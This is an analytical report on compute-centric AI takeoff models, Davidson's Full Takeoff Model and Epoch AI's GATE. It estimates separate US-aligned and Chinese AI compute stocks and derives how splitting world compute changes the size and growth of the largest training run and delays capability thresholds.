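# AI takeoff models with separate US-aligned and Chinese compute stocks

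## Compute-centric takeoff models and their single world economy

An AI takeoff model uses equations to estimate how long artificial intelligence will take to go from doing a modest part of human work to doing nearly all of it. In a compute-centric model, the main driver is computing power, because training a system with more computation enables it to do more kinds of task. Two such models are published in enough detail for others to rebuild them. Davidson developed the Full Takeoff Model at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and presented it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The research institute Epoch AI followed with the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in its white paper *GATE* (2025).

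Both models have one world economy with one stock of AI chips. The real chip market split in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Developers in the United States and allied countries buy the best chips freely, while Chinese developers depend far more on weaker export versions, domestic chips and computing capacity abroad.

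That leaves two stocks of compute growing at different rates, and it is not obvious whether the speed of frontier AI progress then depends on the larger stock or on the world total. Neither model appears to have a published version that divides the world into blocs, so an answer has to start from the models' equations.

### Effective compute and the FLOP gap

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100, the chip Epoch AI uses as a benchmark in *GATE*, performs about 10^15 of them per second, or about 3 × 10^22 if it runs continuously for a year.

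Developers use compute for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters until the model performs well. It needs to be done only once, because the developer can copy the finished parameters. Inference means running the finished model, which uses compute every time. To some extent, a developer can trade one for the other by training a smaller model and running it longer on each problem.

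Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. Effective compute takes account of this:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency is 1 in a chosen base year and rises to 2 if new algorithms halve the FLOP needed for a given result. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. According to the studies that Epoch AI cites, the FLOP needed for a given result halves roughly every 8 to 16 months.

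Epoch AI acknowledges that representing all algorithmic progress with one number is a limitation. Some techniques, such as distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, make existing abilities cheaper without extending what AI can do. A single efficiency figure treats this kind of progress the same as progress that produces new capabilities. This does little harm when a model has only one developer, but more when it has a leader and a follower.

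The last term, the effective FLOP gap (or FLOP gap), is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all tasks divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can do only some early share of them. Researchers measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), so a gap of 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

These terms distinguish three easily confused quantities: the level of effective compute in the largest training run, its growth rate, and the date on which it crosses a threshold. If the largest run grows at a steady 0.5 OOMs per year, it takes 8 years to cross a gap of 4 OOMs between two thresholds. If the run were ten times smaller today but grew just as fast, it would reach every threshold two years later and still take 8 years to cross the gap. The growth rate therefore affects both the dates and the length of takeoff, while the level affects only the dates.

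### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they gave it priority. Automation also requires enough chips to run the AI in place of the people. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary and equates it with AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

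Davidson's method is to divide the FLOP gap by the speed at which it is crossed. The gap is the difference between the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed to train AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess in 2023 was that, with 2020 algorithms, the first would take 10^32 FLOP and the second 10^36, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

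He acknowledged that the evidence for this figure was weak. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, took about 300 times more training compute. He guessed that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, for a total of about 5 orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability among humans and animals suggested about 2. He thought anything from 1 to 8 was plausible.

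The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which Davidson breaks down as follows:

largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

dollars spent on the run = world spending on compute × fraction of world compute in the run

Because these factors multiply, their growth rates add. The world economy comes in at the second line. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind his summary, Davidson treats world spending as a stand-in for the number of chips the world can produce, since he expects factories to be the limit once investors grasp what AI is worth. He guessed that world spending would double about every three years, based on the growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the expansion of munitions output in the Second World War.

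The fraction, by contrast, can only rise so far. Davidson set a realistic maximum near 10% of the compute that the world's chips could perform in a year, for instance by using 30% of all chips for four months. When he wrote, the largest public run used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate he had commissioned put the yearly capacity of the world's discrete graphics chips at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, though he warned that it could be wrong by a factor of ten. That left room for the fraction to grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, but he expected ordinary growth in training runs to reduce this to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030.

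Davidson's text is less clear about how fast the fraction rises. In the summary, he writes that it grows roughly threefold per year and gives a growth rate of 72% in brackets, but these figures do not match. He uses continuous growth rates, so 72% is about a doubling each year, while tripling requires about 110%. The long report contains both 75% and 110%. His simple calculation of takeoff uses the slower rate, allowing three years for the fraction to rise tenfold.

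A rising fraction lets a developer cross part of the gap without any growth in the world's chip stock. Davidson thought this could make takeoff extremely fast. He pictured one large actor buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and making the largest run a hundred times bigger. Once the fraction reaches its maximum, further progress at the frontier depends only on growth in the chip stock and improvements in chips and software.

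Research spending drives the last two. Davidson fitted a standard model from growth economics, in which each doubling of cumulative research spending produces a fixed number of doublings in efficiency. He estimated from past data that this number is about 5 for hardware (FLOP per dollar) and about 1.25 for software. The hardware estimate is based on decades of data about chip prices and semiconductor research. He had only proxies for software, such as the number of authors on machine-learning papers, and he called the data massively uncertain.

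His three headline figures for takeoff come from adding detail in stages:

- A toy model without any AI help in research gives about 8 years. The rising fraction covers 1 of the 4 OOMs, and everything else covers the remaining 3 at about 0.4 OOMs per year.
- The Full Takeoff Model with his best-guess inputs gives about 5 years. Extra bottlenecks first lengthen takeoff to 12 years, and AI automation of research and production then shortens it by a factor of about 2.5.
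- The median of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs is about 3 years, partly because the median gap in those draws is 3.3 OOMs. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5.

The model's online documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years. Davidson's personal estimate, which allows for things the model leaves out, also had a median of 3 years, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

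The step from 12 years to 5 depends on a feedback loop. The core of the model is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute. In every time step, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and AI then takes over those tasks in all three sectors. If AI does half the tasks in a research field, the researchers can concentrate on the other half, so yearly progress at least doubles. Faster research makes the next largest training run bigger, which lets AI take over more tasks. Davidson assumes that investment speeds up once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, a point he calls "wake up".

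These numbers date from 2023. Epoch AI's default value for the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP, about 25 times Davidson's figure for mid-2022. The model's structure is less outdated than its inputs, and the structure is what matters for modelling a world divided between US-aligned and Chinese compute.

### GATE

Davidson assumes how fast investment grows, whereas Epoch AI's GATE model calculates the optimal level of world investment. In GATE, a single planner divides world output each year between consumption, computer hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides the available compute between training and inference. The planner makes these choices to maximise the discounted lifetime welfare of a representative household.

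The first law concerns the largest training run, C_T:

dC_T/dt = D

Here D is the effective compute that the planner devotes to training each year. GATE treats training as one continuous run, to which each year's compute is added. Epoch AI defends this by arguing that training budgets grow exponentially, so recent additions are much larger than earlier ones.

A short derivation connects this law to Davidson's equation. If D grows at a steady rate g, the accumulated run settles at D/g and grows at g as well. And D is by definition the training fraction (u) times the physical compute stock (Q) times software efficiency (S). In the long run, then,

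growth of largest run = growth of u + growth of Q + growth of S

This is the same sum Davidson uses, except that growth in the compute stock combines his terms for chip spending and FLOP per dollar. When u stops rising, the frontier's growth rate equals the growth rate of the stock plus that of software.

The second pair of laws governs efficiency. Write E for the efficiency of either hardware or software, and I for yearly research investment in it:

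growth rate of E = θ × E^(−φ) × I^λ

The constant θ sets the scale, and the exponent λ determines how much extra money helps. At Epoch AI's default of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10% at first. The exponent φ represents how good ideas become harder to find, so that the same budget buys slower growth as efficiency rises. For efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate, investment has to grow too, and efficiency then grows λ/φ times as fast as investment. With the default exponents, each doubling of spending yields about 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency and about 0.44 doublings of software efficiency.

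These returns are much lower than Davidson's 5 and 1.25, although Epoch AI started from almost the same estimates. They are lower because Epoch AI assumes that extra money translates only partly into extra research labour, and scales λ down by about 0.35 to reflect this. It also adds ceilings, so growth slows as either efficiency approaches a physical or mathematical limit.

The third law describes the compute stock:

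dQ/dt = H × i − δQ

Investment i, net of the extra costs of expanding quickly, buys chips at the current hardware efficiency H, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year. The default δ is 30%, which Epoch AI took from the failure record of a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Because H applies when chips are bought, hardware research helps only new chips, while a software improvement raises the value of every chip already installed. Anyone with access to better software can benefit from it without buying anything, and in GATE everyone has access.

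Finally, the share of tasks that AI can automate depends on the largest run. Let T be the effective compute needed to automate everything, Δ the FLOP gap in OOMs and f₀ the share of tasks automated at the start. While C is between the bottom of the gap and T, Epoch AI's formula simplifies to

automated share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ)

C is the size of the largest training run, adjusted for extra inference. If AI can run 100 times longer on hard problems, for example, that may count as much as a training run ten times larger. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in C automates another quarter of the tasks that were left at the start. So within the gap, the yearly gain in automation depends on C's growth rate, not its level, which determines when the process begins.

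Digital workers, which are copies of AI systems running on inference compute, then join human workers in producing output, and the planner reinvests part of that output. The tasks that humans do still limit output because GATE treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

*GATE: Modeling the Trajectory of AI and Automation* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of its model, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, even with modest returns to research, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average rate of about 3% per year.

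Epoch AI advises against reading these results as precise predictions, because with the default settings the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic. The model's documentation describes the outputs as conditional forecasts that do not represent Epoch AI's own view of the future. For this report, the dollar figures matter less than the assumption behind them that a planner has perfect foresight and can draw on the whole world's income.

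### Where the two models pool the world

Neither set of equations contains a country. The table shows what each model combines.

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | World compute, a fraction of which goes into one run | One stock, Q |
| Largest run | One, with a maximum near 10% of a year's world compute | One, which accumulates all training compute |
| Research | World spending raises one level of hardware and one of software | The same |
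| Investment decisions | Preset growth rates that change at one worldwide "wake up" | One planner |
| Output | Gross world product | Gross world product |

The models differ more in how they treat the largest training run than the table suggests. In Davidson's model, the largest run always uses only a minority of the world's compute, and that fraction can account for rival developers training separately. A run that uses 10% of world compute requires a very large owner of compute, but not worldwide cooperation.

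GATE adds all the compute that anyone devotes to training, D, to a single run. If two laboratories each trained a model on 10^26 FLOP, GATE would count one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, though neither laboratory would have a model trained on that much compute. By default, the only limit on the run is that training and inference together cannot exceed the available effective compute. Users can also impose a limit on large runs, which Epoch AI suggests as a way to study regulation.

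The model pools research just as completely. For hardware, Epoch AI started with the research budgets of five American, Taiwanese and Dutch firms (Intel, TSMC, AMD, Nvidia and ASML), assumed that about 100 firms worldwide follow a similar pattern, and arrived at roughly $100 billion a year. For software, it multiplied an assumed 50,000 AI researchers by $100,000 each to get $5 billion. All this money raises a single value of H, which applies to every new chip, and a single value of S, which applies to every installed chip. The model therefore treats every laboratory as if it immediately learned every other laboratory's methods, and every chip buyer as if it could order from the best factory.

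Davidson's research equations also assume a single world economy, and he extends this assumption to AI researchers. As AI takes over research tasks, a growing share of the world's effective compute works on a single body of software. In the "wake up", investors and governments everywhere change their behaviour at the same threshold, 6% of tasks, including those whose own developers have not reached it.

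Pooling is a reasonable first step for estimating the pace of takeoff in a world where chips and ideas move freely, and it keeps the models small enough to solve. But a user cannot then represent a smaller Chinese stock by changing one input. Lowering Q in GATE leaves the whole world with less compute, and the planner responds by investing more everywhere. A two-bloc model needs a separate stock and largest run for each bloc, plus a rule for how much each side's research helps the other.

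### The planner and market rivalry

Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid what it calls potentially arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. *GATE* lists as a limitation that this approach "abstracts away from real-world market structures and strategic behavior among AI firms". The model may therefore get the pace and pattern of progress wrong, because its planner coordinates investments that in reality come from competing laboratories. It cannot represent a firm that holds back a system because competition is weak or rushes one because competition is strong. It also has no prices, wages or interest rates. Epoch AI names a market version of the model as a priority for later work.

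Davidson's model has no planner, but it has a related weakness. It does not model actors' incentives to invest in training runs and research, so a rival's progress cannot cause anyone in it to spend more. Davidson lists this omission as a limitation and describes his substitute, a change in growth rates at "wake up", as a set of hacky assumptions.

Firms tend to spend less on research than a planner would, because competitors learn from it and firms capture only part of the benefit. Epoch AI offers one correction for this in GATE, an optional setting that makes the planner underestimate what research achieves. The planner bases its investment plan on this underestimate and keeps to it even when research turns out better than expected, so hardware and software improve more slowly.

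Epoch AI designed the setting to correct for too little research, though it mentions that users can also explore overinvestment with it. In an outside review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub was positive about the model overall and considered a planner a reasonable place to start. His main reservations concerned how GATE treats AI labour and its relation to human work. But he also pointed out that in a winner-take-all market some firms may overinvest in the short run to secure a claim on later monopoly profits, which acts like a subsidy to research. He added that firms also ignore the harm their research might do, including the loss of control over weapons and political instability, so it is not obvious that the world does too little AI research. He advised adding taxes and subsidies, which economists call wedges, to see how the paths change. He thought this would take little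 work and could have large effects on timelines.

Golub also made the best case for the planner. He noted that, leaving aside research spillovers, the planner's solution matches the outcome of a competitive market if markets are sufficiently complete, which is a standard result in economics. If every chip goes to whoever values it most, many competing buyers will make the same investments as one sensible planner.

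The condition matters here because an export control is a deliberate gap in the market. A Chinese laboratory may be willing to pay more for an advanced chip than any American buyer and still be unable to get it legally. Golub's argument can therefore justify using a planner much more easily for the firms inside one bloc, where chips are traded, than for the two blocs together. His wedges alone would not represent this gap, because a tax or subsidy changes how much GATE's planner invests but still leaves the chips in a single world stock and the training compute in a single run.

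## How much AI compute each bloc has and how fast it grows

A two-bloc model needs a starting level and a growth rate for each compute stock. Almost all the public estimates come from Epoch AI, which pieces them together from company accounts, customs records, press reports and satellite images. The Chinese figures are the least reliable, because some of China's chips are smuggled in and its developers also use chips in other countries.

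### The size of the world stock

Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplying by the number of chips sold. An H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, counts as 0.15 of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77.

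These are ratings on paper, and real performance can differ greatly because it also depends on memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) uses quarterly data from Epoch AI to put the world's stock of AI compute at about 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 17.1 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure includes only the first few weeks of Nvidia's final-quarter sales. Epoch AI has since estimated that the stock tripled during 2025, which would bring it to about 20.6 million. If it grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach roughly 54 million by the end of the year.

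Chipmakers rarely disclose how many of each chip they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates sales from revenue. According to its *Methodology*, it divides Nvidia's revenue from each type of chip by an estimated average price. For sales outside China through October 2025, this gives 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation and 2.5 million of the next one, Blackwell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals of 4 million and 3 million, so the method seems accurate to within about 15%. Huawei has published nothing comparable, and Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei's sales.

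The totals include every chip sold since 2022, even those that have since failed. At GATE's wear rate of 30% a year, the working part of a stock that triples every year (a continuous growth rate of 1.10) is 1.10/(1.10 + 0.30), or 79% of the total. Using these totals in GATE therefore requires lowering them by about a fifth. This correction leaves the growth rates unchanged and moves China's share by only about 0.2 percentage points.

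### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI published these shares in October 2026 with its chip-imports explorer, which combines customs records with data on domestic production, including China's.

An older data set gave China a larger share. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. A GPU is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and a cluster is a group of them linked to work together.

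The main difference is coverage. The cluster data comes from a list of individual supercomputers that researchers found in public sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the data, estimates that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. When coverage is this low, slightly better coverage of one country can shift the shares a lot. For example, if China's true share was 10% and the researchers had found 22% of Chinese capacity but 14% of everyone else's, their list would have shown China at 15%.

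They may also have found too little compute in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. That would imply a true share above 15% in 2025, but the sales data put China at about 13% at the end of that year, even with a generous allowance for smuggling.

Timing also explains some of the gap. In Epoch AI's sales data, the chips that Nvidia and Huawei sell mainly to Chinese customers fell from 7.7% of the world total in September 2024 to 5.8% a year later. The stock is also growing so quickly that most of the compute in the October 2026 count is newer than the cluster data.

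The customs-based shares are the better starting point for a model because they cover most of the market. Their weakness is that knowing a chip's location is not enough to identify who uses it.

### Owners, smugglers and foreign clouds

China's share of compute is smallest when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. That figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought legally.

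The share is so low partly because export rules made the chips Nvidia sold in China expensive for the compute they provide. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $12,000, an H20 costs about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 costs about $25,000. When Nvidia could sell the H20 freely, the chip accounted for about 13% of the company's AI chip revenue but only about 4% of the computing power it sold.

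The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same flow in two ways:

- **Diversion.** Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that went missing from legitimate supply chains. Half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light and made a deduction for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The median is 530,000.
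- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each one handles, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor. The median is 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved quantities. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%, and bases its central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also averages random draws from the two estimates, which it acknowledges narrows the interval, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

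Smuggled chips are already counted in Nvidia's sales, so they shift compute from one bloc's stock to the other's without changing the world total. Excluding them, China had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the A800, H800, H20 and Ascend chips in Epoch AI's sales data. Adding them raises China's stock to 1.4 million at the low end of the smuggling estimate, 1.7 million at the median and 2.7 million at the high end, or 7%, 8.5% and 13% of the world stock. Between the low and high ends, China's stock roughly doubles, while the stock outside China shrinks by only about 7%.

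The median of 8.5% is close to the 10% that Epoch AI found by location. Some of the smuggled hardware may appear in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. US export controls generally allow this but restrict who can rent the chips and what they can be used for. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, counts rented chips along with imported chips, smuggled chips and chips from Chinese companies. It concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, mostly from Chinese companies' chips and rented chips.

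| What counts as China's | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| Known clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% |
| Chips in China, from customs and production data, since 2022 | About 10% |
| Legal purchases by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 8.5% (7–13%) |
| All compute that Chinese developers can use, including foreign clouds | About 12.5% |

The American share depends less on whether compute is counted by owner or by location. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. This is close to the 72% located in the United States, although Google's chips in Europe count only towards the 71% and SpaceX's chips in Tennessee count only towards the 72%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so the 71% also includes any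 that these five rent to Chinese customers.

For a takeoff model, the practical choice is to count compute by location. Access is the most relevant definition in principle, because a developer can train on any chips it can use. But a bloc can suddenly lose rented compute if the other bloc's government bans the rentals, and nobody has published a time series of China's access.

### Horinger

Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on sales data. The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The estimate combines the amount of power that the cooling equipment visible in the images could support, Huawei's disclosures, and the efficiency of its chips. Blurred colours over the cooling fans showed that they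 were spinning, which meant that a building was in use.

Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The capacity ratio between the two sites is about 14 to 1, twice the ratio of US to Chinese compute. The gap in national stocks may therefore understate the gap in what a developer can use in one place, although one pair of sites cannot establish how concentrated each country's compute is.

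Capacity at the Horinger site rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, growing about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028, which would slow growth to about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Horinger holds less than 5% of China's compute, so its growth is a poor guide to the country's.

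### Growth rates

The world's compute has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's report. Epoch AI estimated this rate, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, by fitting a constant growth rate to quarterly chip sales. It is an average over a period in which growth slowed. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT, but Epoch AI finds they have grown only about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

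Such a slowdown affects the stock's growth only after a delay. The measured stock grew 4.4-fold in 2024, partly because Epoch AI's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin that year. It then grew threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold over the latest year. The long-run average of 3.3-fold per year equals 0.52 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, and the latest rate equals 0.41. A model that starts in late 2026 should use a rate near 0.41.

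No source appears to have published separate growth rates for the two blocs, but they can be calculated from estimates of their compute stocks at different dates. The table below gives the rates for 2025, using Epoch AI's figures for Chinese-market chips and its median estimates of smuggling in each year. Stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
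| Nvidia A800, H800 and H20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.3× |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.18 | 0.71 | 3.9× |
| Smuggled chips | 0.16 | 0.64 | 4.0× |
| **China** | **0.64** | **1.73** | **2.7×** |
| **World outside China** | **6.24** | **18.9** | **3.0×** |

Growth in China's compute stock came almost entirely from Huawei and smuggling. Legal Nvidia sales nearly stopped after April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip.

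Without smuggling, China's stock would have grown only 2.3-fold. Using the low end of Epoch AI's interval in both years gives 2.5-fold growth, and using the high end gives 3.1-fold, slightly faster than the rest of the world. So China's stock probably grew more slowly than the rest of the world's in 2025, but it may have kept pace.

The sum behind the Chinese growth rate is also incomplete. It leaves out Huawei chips from before 2024 and the Nvidia chips that China bought before export controls, which makes growth look faster than it was. It also leaves out AMD and smaller Chinese chipmakers, whose recent sales would raise the rate. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally.

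There is no comparable calculation for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year, so the growth of China's compute stock depends heavily on what it can import, legally or illegally.

The five large cloud and internet companies offer a rough guide to US compute. They owned 63% of the world's 2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2024 (about 1.6 million) and 71% of 20.6 million at the end of 2025 (about 14.6 million). Their stock grew 3.6-fold per year over those 21 months, a growth factor about 7% higher than the world's 3.3. If the American stock outgrew the world's by the same margin in 2025, when the world stock tripled, it grew about 3.2-fold that year. This estimate may be slightly too high, since the five companies could have gained some of their share from other American owners.

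World growth is the average of the blocs' growth, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. For 2025, that is 0.91 × 3.03 + 0.09 × 2.7 = 3.0. Because China's weight is small, the world figure is always close to growth outside China but can be far from China's own growth. Even if China's stock had not grown at all in 2025, the world's would have grown 2.8-fold.

### Which countries count as US-aligned

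The remaining 18% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. Whether it belongs to the US-aligned bloc depends on who can use it. US companies own many data centres abroad, and more are being built. In Abu Dhabi, for example, the Emirati company G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus that it will operate with several American companies. But Chinese developers can rent chips abroad too, and countries that buy from Nvidia today may not support American policy in the future.

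The US-aligned share of AI compute, s, depends on which chips count as US-aligned. A narrow definition counts only chips in the United States, which gives s = 0.72. The 18% of compute outside both the United States and China then belongs to neither bloc, and a modeller should not assign it to China. A broad definition counts all chips outside China, which gives s = 0.90. Counting the foreign chips that Chinese developers rent as Chinese would lower the broad share to roughly 0.875.

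| | US alone | Everyone outside China |
|---|---|---|
| US-aligned share of world compute (s) | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| China's share | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share in neither bloc | 0.18 | 0 |
| US-aligned stock divided by China's | 7.2 | 9 |
| Growth of US-aligned stock in 2025 | About 3.2× | About 3.0× |
| Growth of China's stock in 2025 | About 2.7× | About 2.7× |

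## The largest training run when world compute is divided

A developer can train only on chips that it controls and can link together. Since no laboratory can combine the US-aligned and Chinese compute stocks, a two-bloc model must calculate the largest run in each bloc and take the larger of the two. The rule below is derived from equations published by Davidson and Epoch AI.

### The two-bloc rule

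In a one-world model, the largest run is proportional to u × S × Q, where u is the training fraction, S is software efficiency and Q is the world's compute stock. Let A be the bloc with more compute and B the bloc with less. Then:

largest run in A = u_A × S_A × Q_A

largest run in B = u_B × S_B × Q_B

frontier = the larger of these two runs

Suppose that both blocs have equally good software and put the same fraction of their compute into their largest run. The bloc with more chips then has the larger run. Its stock is a share s of the world's, so

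frontier = u × S × s × Q = s × the one-world frontier

If everyone outside China counts as one bloc, s is 0.90 and the frontier run is 10% smaller than in a one-world model. If the bloc includes only chips in the United States, s is 0.72 and the run is 28% smaller.

That is the effect on the level of frontier compute. The effect on its growth is different:

frontier speed = growth of u + growth of S + g_A

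where g_A is the growth rate of the leading bloc's stock. A one-world model has the world's growth rate, g_W, in place of g_A. (Both are continuous rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors.) World growth is the share-weighted average:

g_W = s × g_A + (1 − s) × g_B

Subtracting this from g_A gives the error that comes from using the world's rate:

g_A − g_W = (1 − s) × (g_A − g_B)

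Frontier speed therefore depends on the growth of the larger bloc's compute, not the world total. The two growth rates differ substantially only if the smaller bloc has a sizeable share of the world's compute and grows at a very different rate from the larger one. In 2025, compute outside China grew about 3.03-fold and China's about 2.7-fold, a difference of 0.115 in continuous growth rates. China began the year with 9% of the world's stock, so using the world's rate in place of the larger bloc's gives an error of 0.09 × 0.115, or about 0.01, which is too small to detect with existing data on AI chips.

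If compute grows at the same rate in both blocs, the leading bloc's share, s, stays constant. The largest training run is then smaller than in a one-world model but grows at the same rate, so the one-world model makes no error in the growth rate. This also holds for GATE, where the largest run accumulates all past training compute. A bloc with a constant share adds s times as much compute to its run each year as the one-world model does, so its accumulated run settles at s times the one-world run.

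### How long the split delays each threshold

A lower frontier reaches every threshold later. Suppose that the one-world frontier reaches some threshold X on a certain date. The leading bloc's largest run is then only s × X, so it still has to grow by a factor of 1/s. At a constant growth rate g, this takes

delay = ln(1/s) / g

Here g is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest run. If the training fraction is constant, g equals the growth rate of the leading bloc's compute stock plus that of software.

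For the United States alone, with s = 0.72 and compute growing 3.3-fold per year, the delay before accounting for software is ln(1/0.72) / ln(3.3) = 0.329 / 1.194 = 0.275 years, or 3.3 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth, 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold per year, gives a delay of 2.8 to 4.0 months.

Better software shortens the delay because the bloc makes up the missing factor faster. By default, software efficiency in *GATE* initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, which is about a doubling each year. The table gives the delay in months under several assumptions.

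| Yearly growth | s = 0.90 | s = 0.72 | s = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 3.3×, software constant | 1.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Compute 2.6×, software constant | 1.3 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Compute 2.25×, software constant | 1.6 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| Compute 3.3×, software 2× | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Compute 2.6×, software 2× | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

The last row is the best guess for late 2026, because the world's stock grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. Epoch AI finds some evidence in quarterly chip sales that growth is slowing, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's own AI chips, however, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

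The 2.25-fold row is a slower case based on AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the background research for a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027, with chips improving 1.35-fold per year and production growing 1.65-fold. So far its projection of the stock's size has been roughly right. Two years of 2.25-fold annual growth from 10 million gives about 51 million at the end of 2026, compared with about 54 million based on Epoch AI's figures.

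The software growth rate is the least well-supported number in the table. *GATE* also cites studies that found software improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, or 2.5-fold, which would shorten the delays in the 3.3-fold case by another tenth. Those studies cover progress up to about 2024. If software progress has since sped up, the delays are shorter still, and the rows with constant software can serve as upper limits on them.

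When the two blocs together hold all the world's compute, the larger one has at least half, so the delay cannot exceed ln 2 / g. That is five months at the growth rates in the last row. The delay could be longer only if the world's compute were split into three or more separate stocks.

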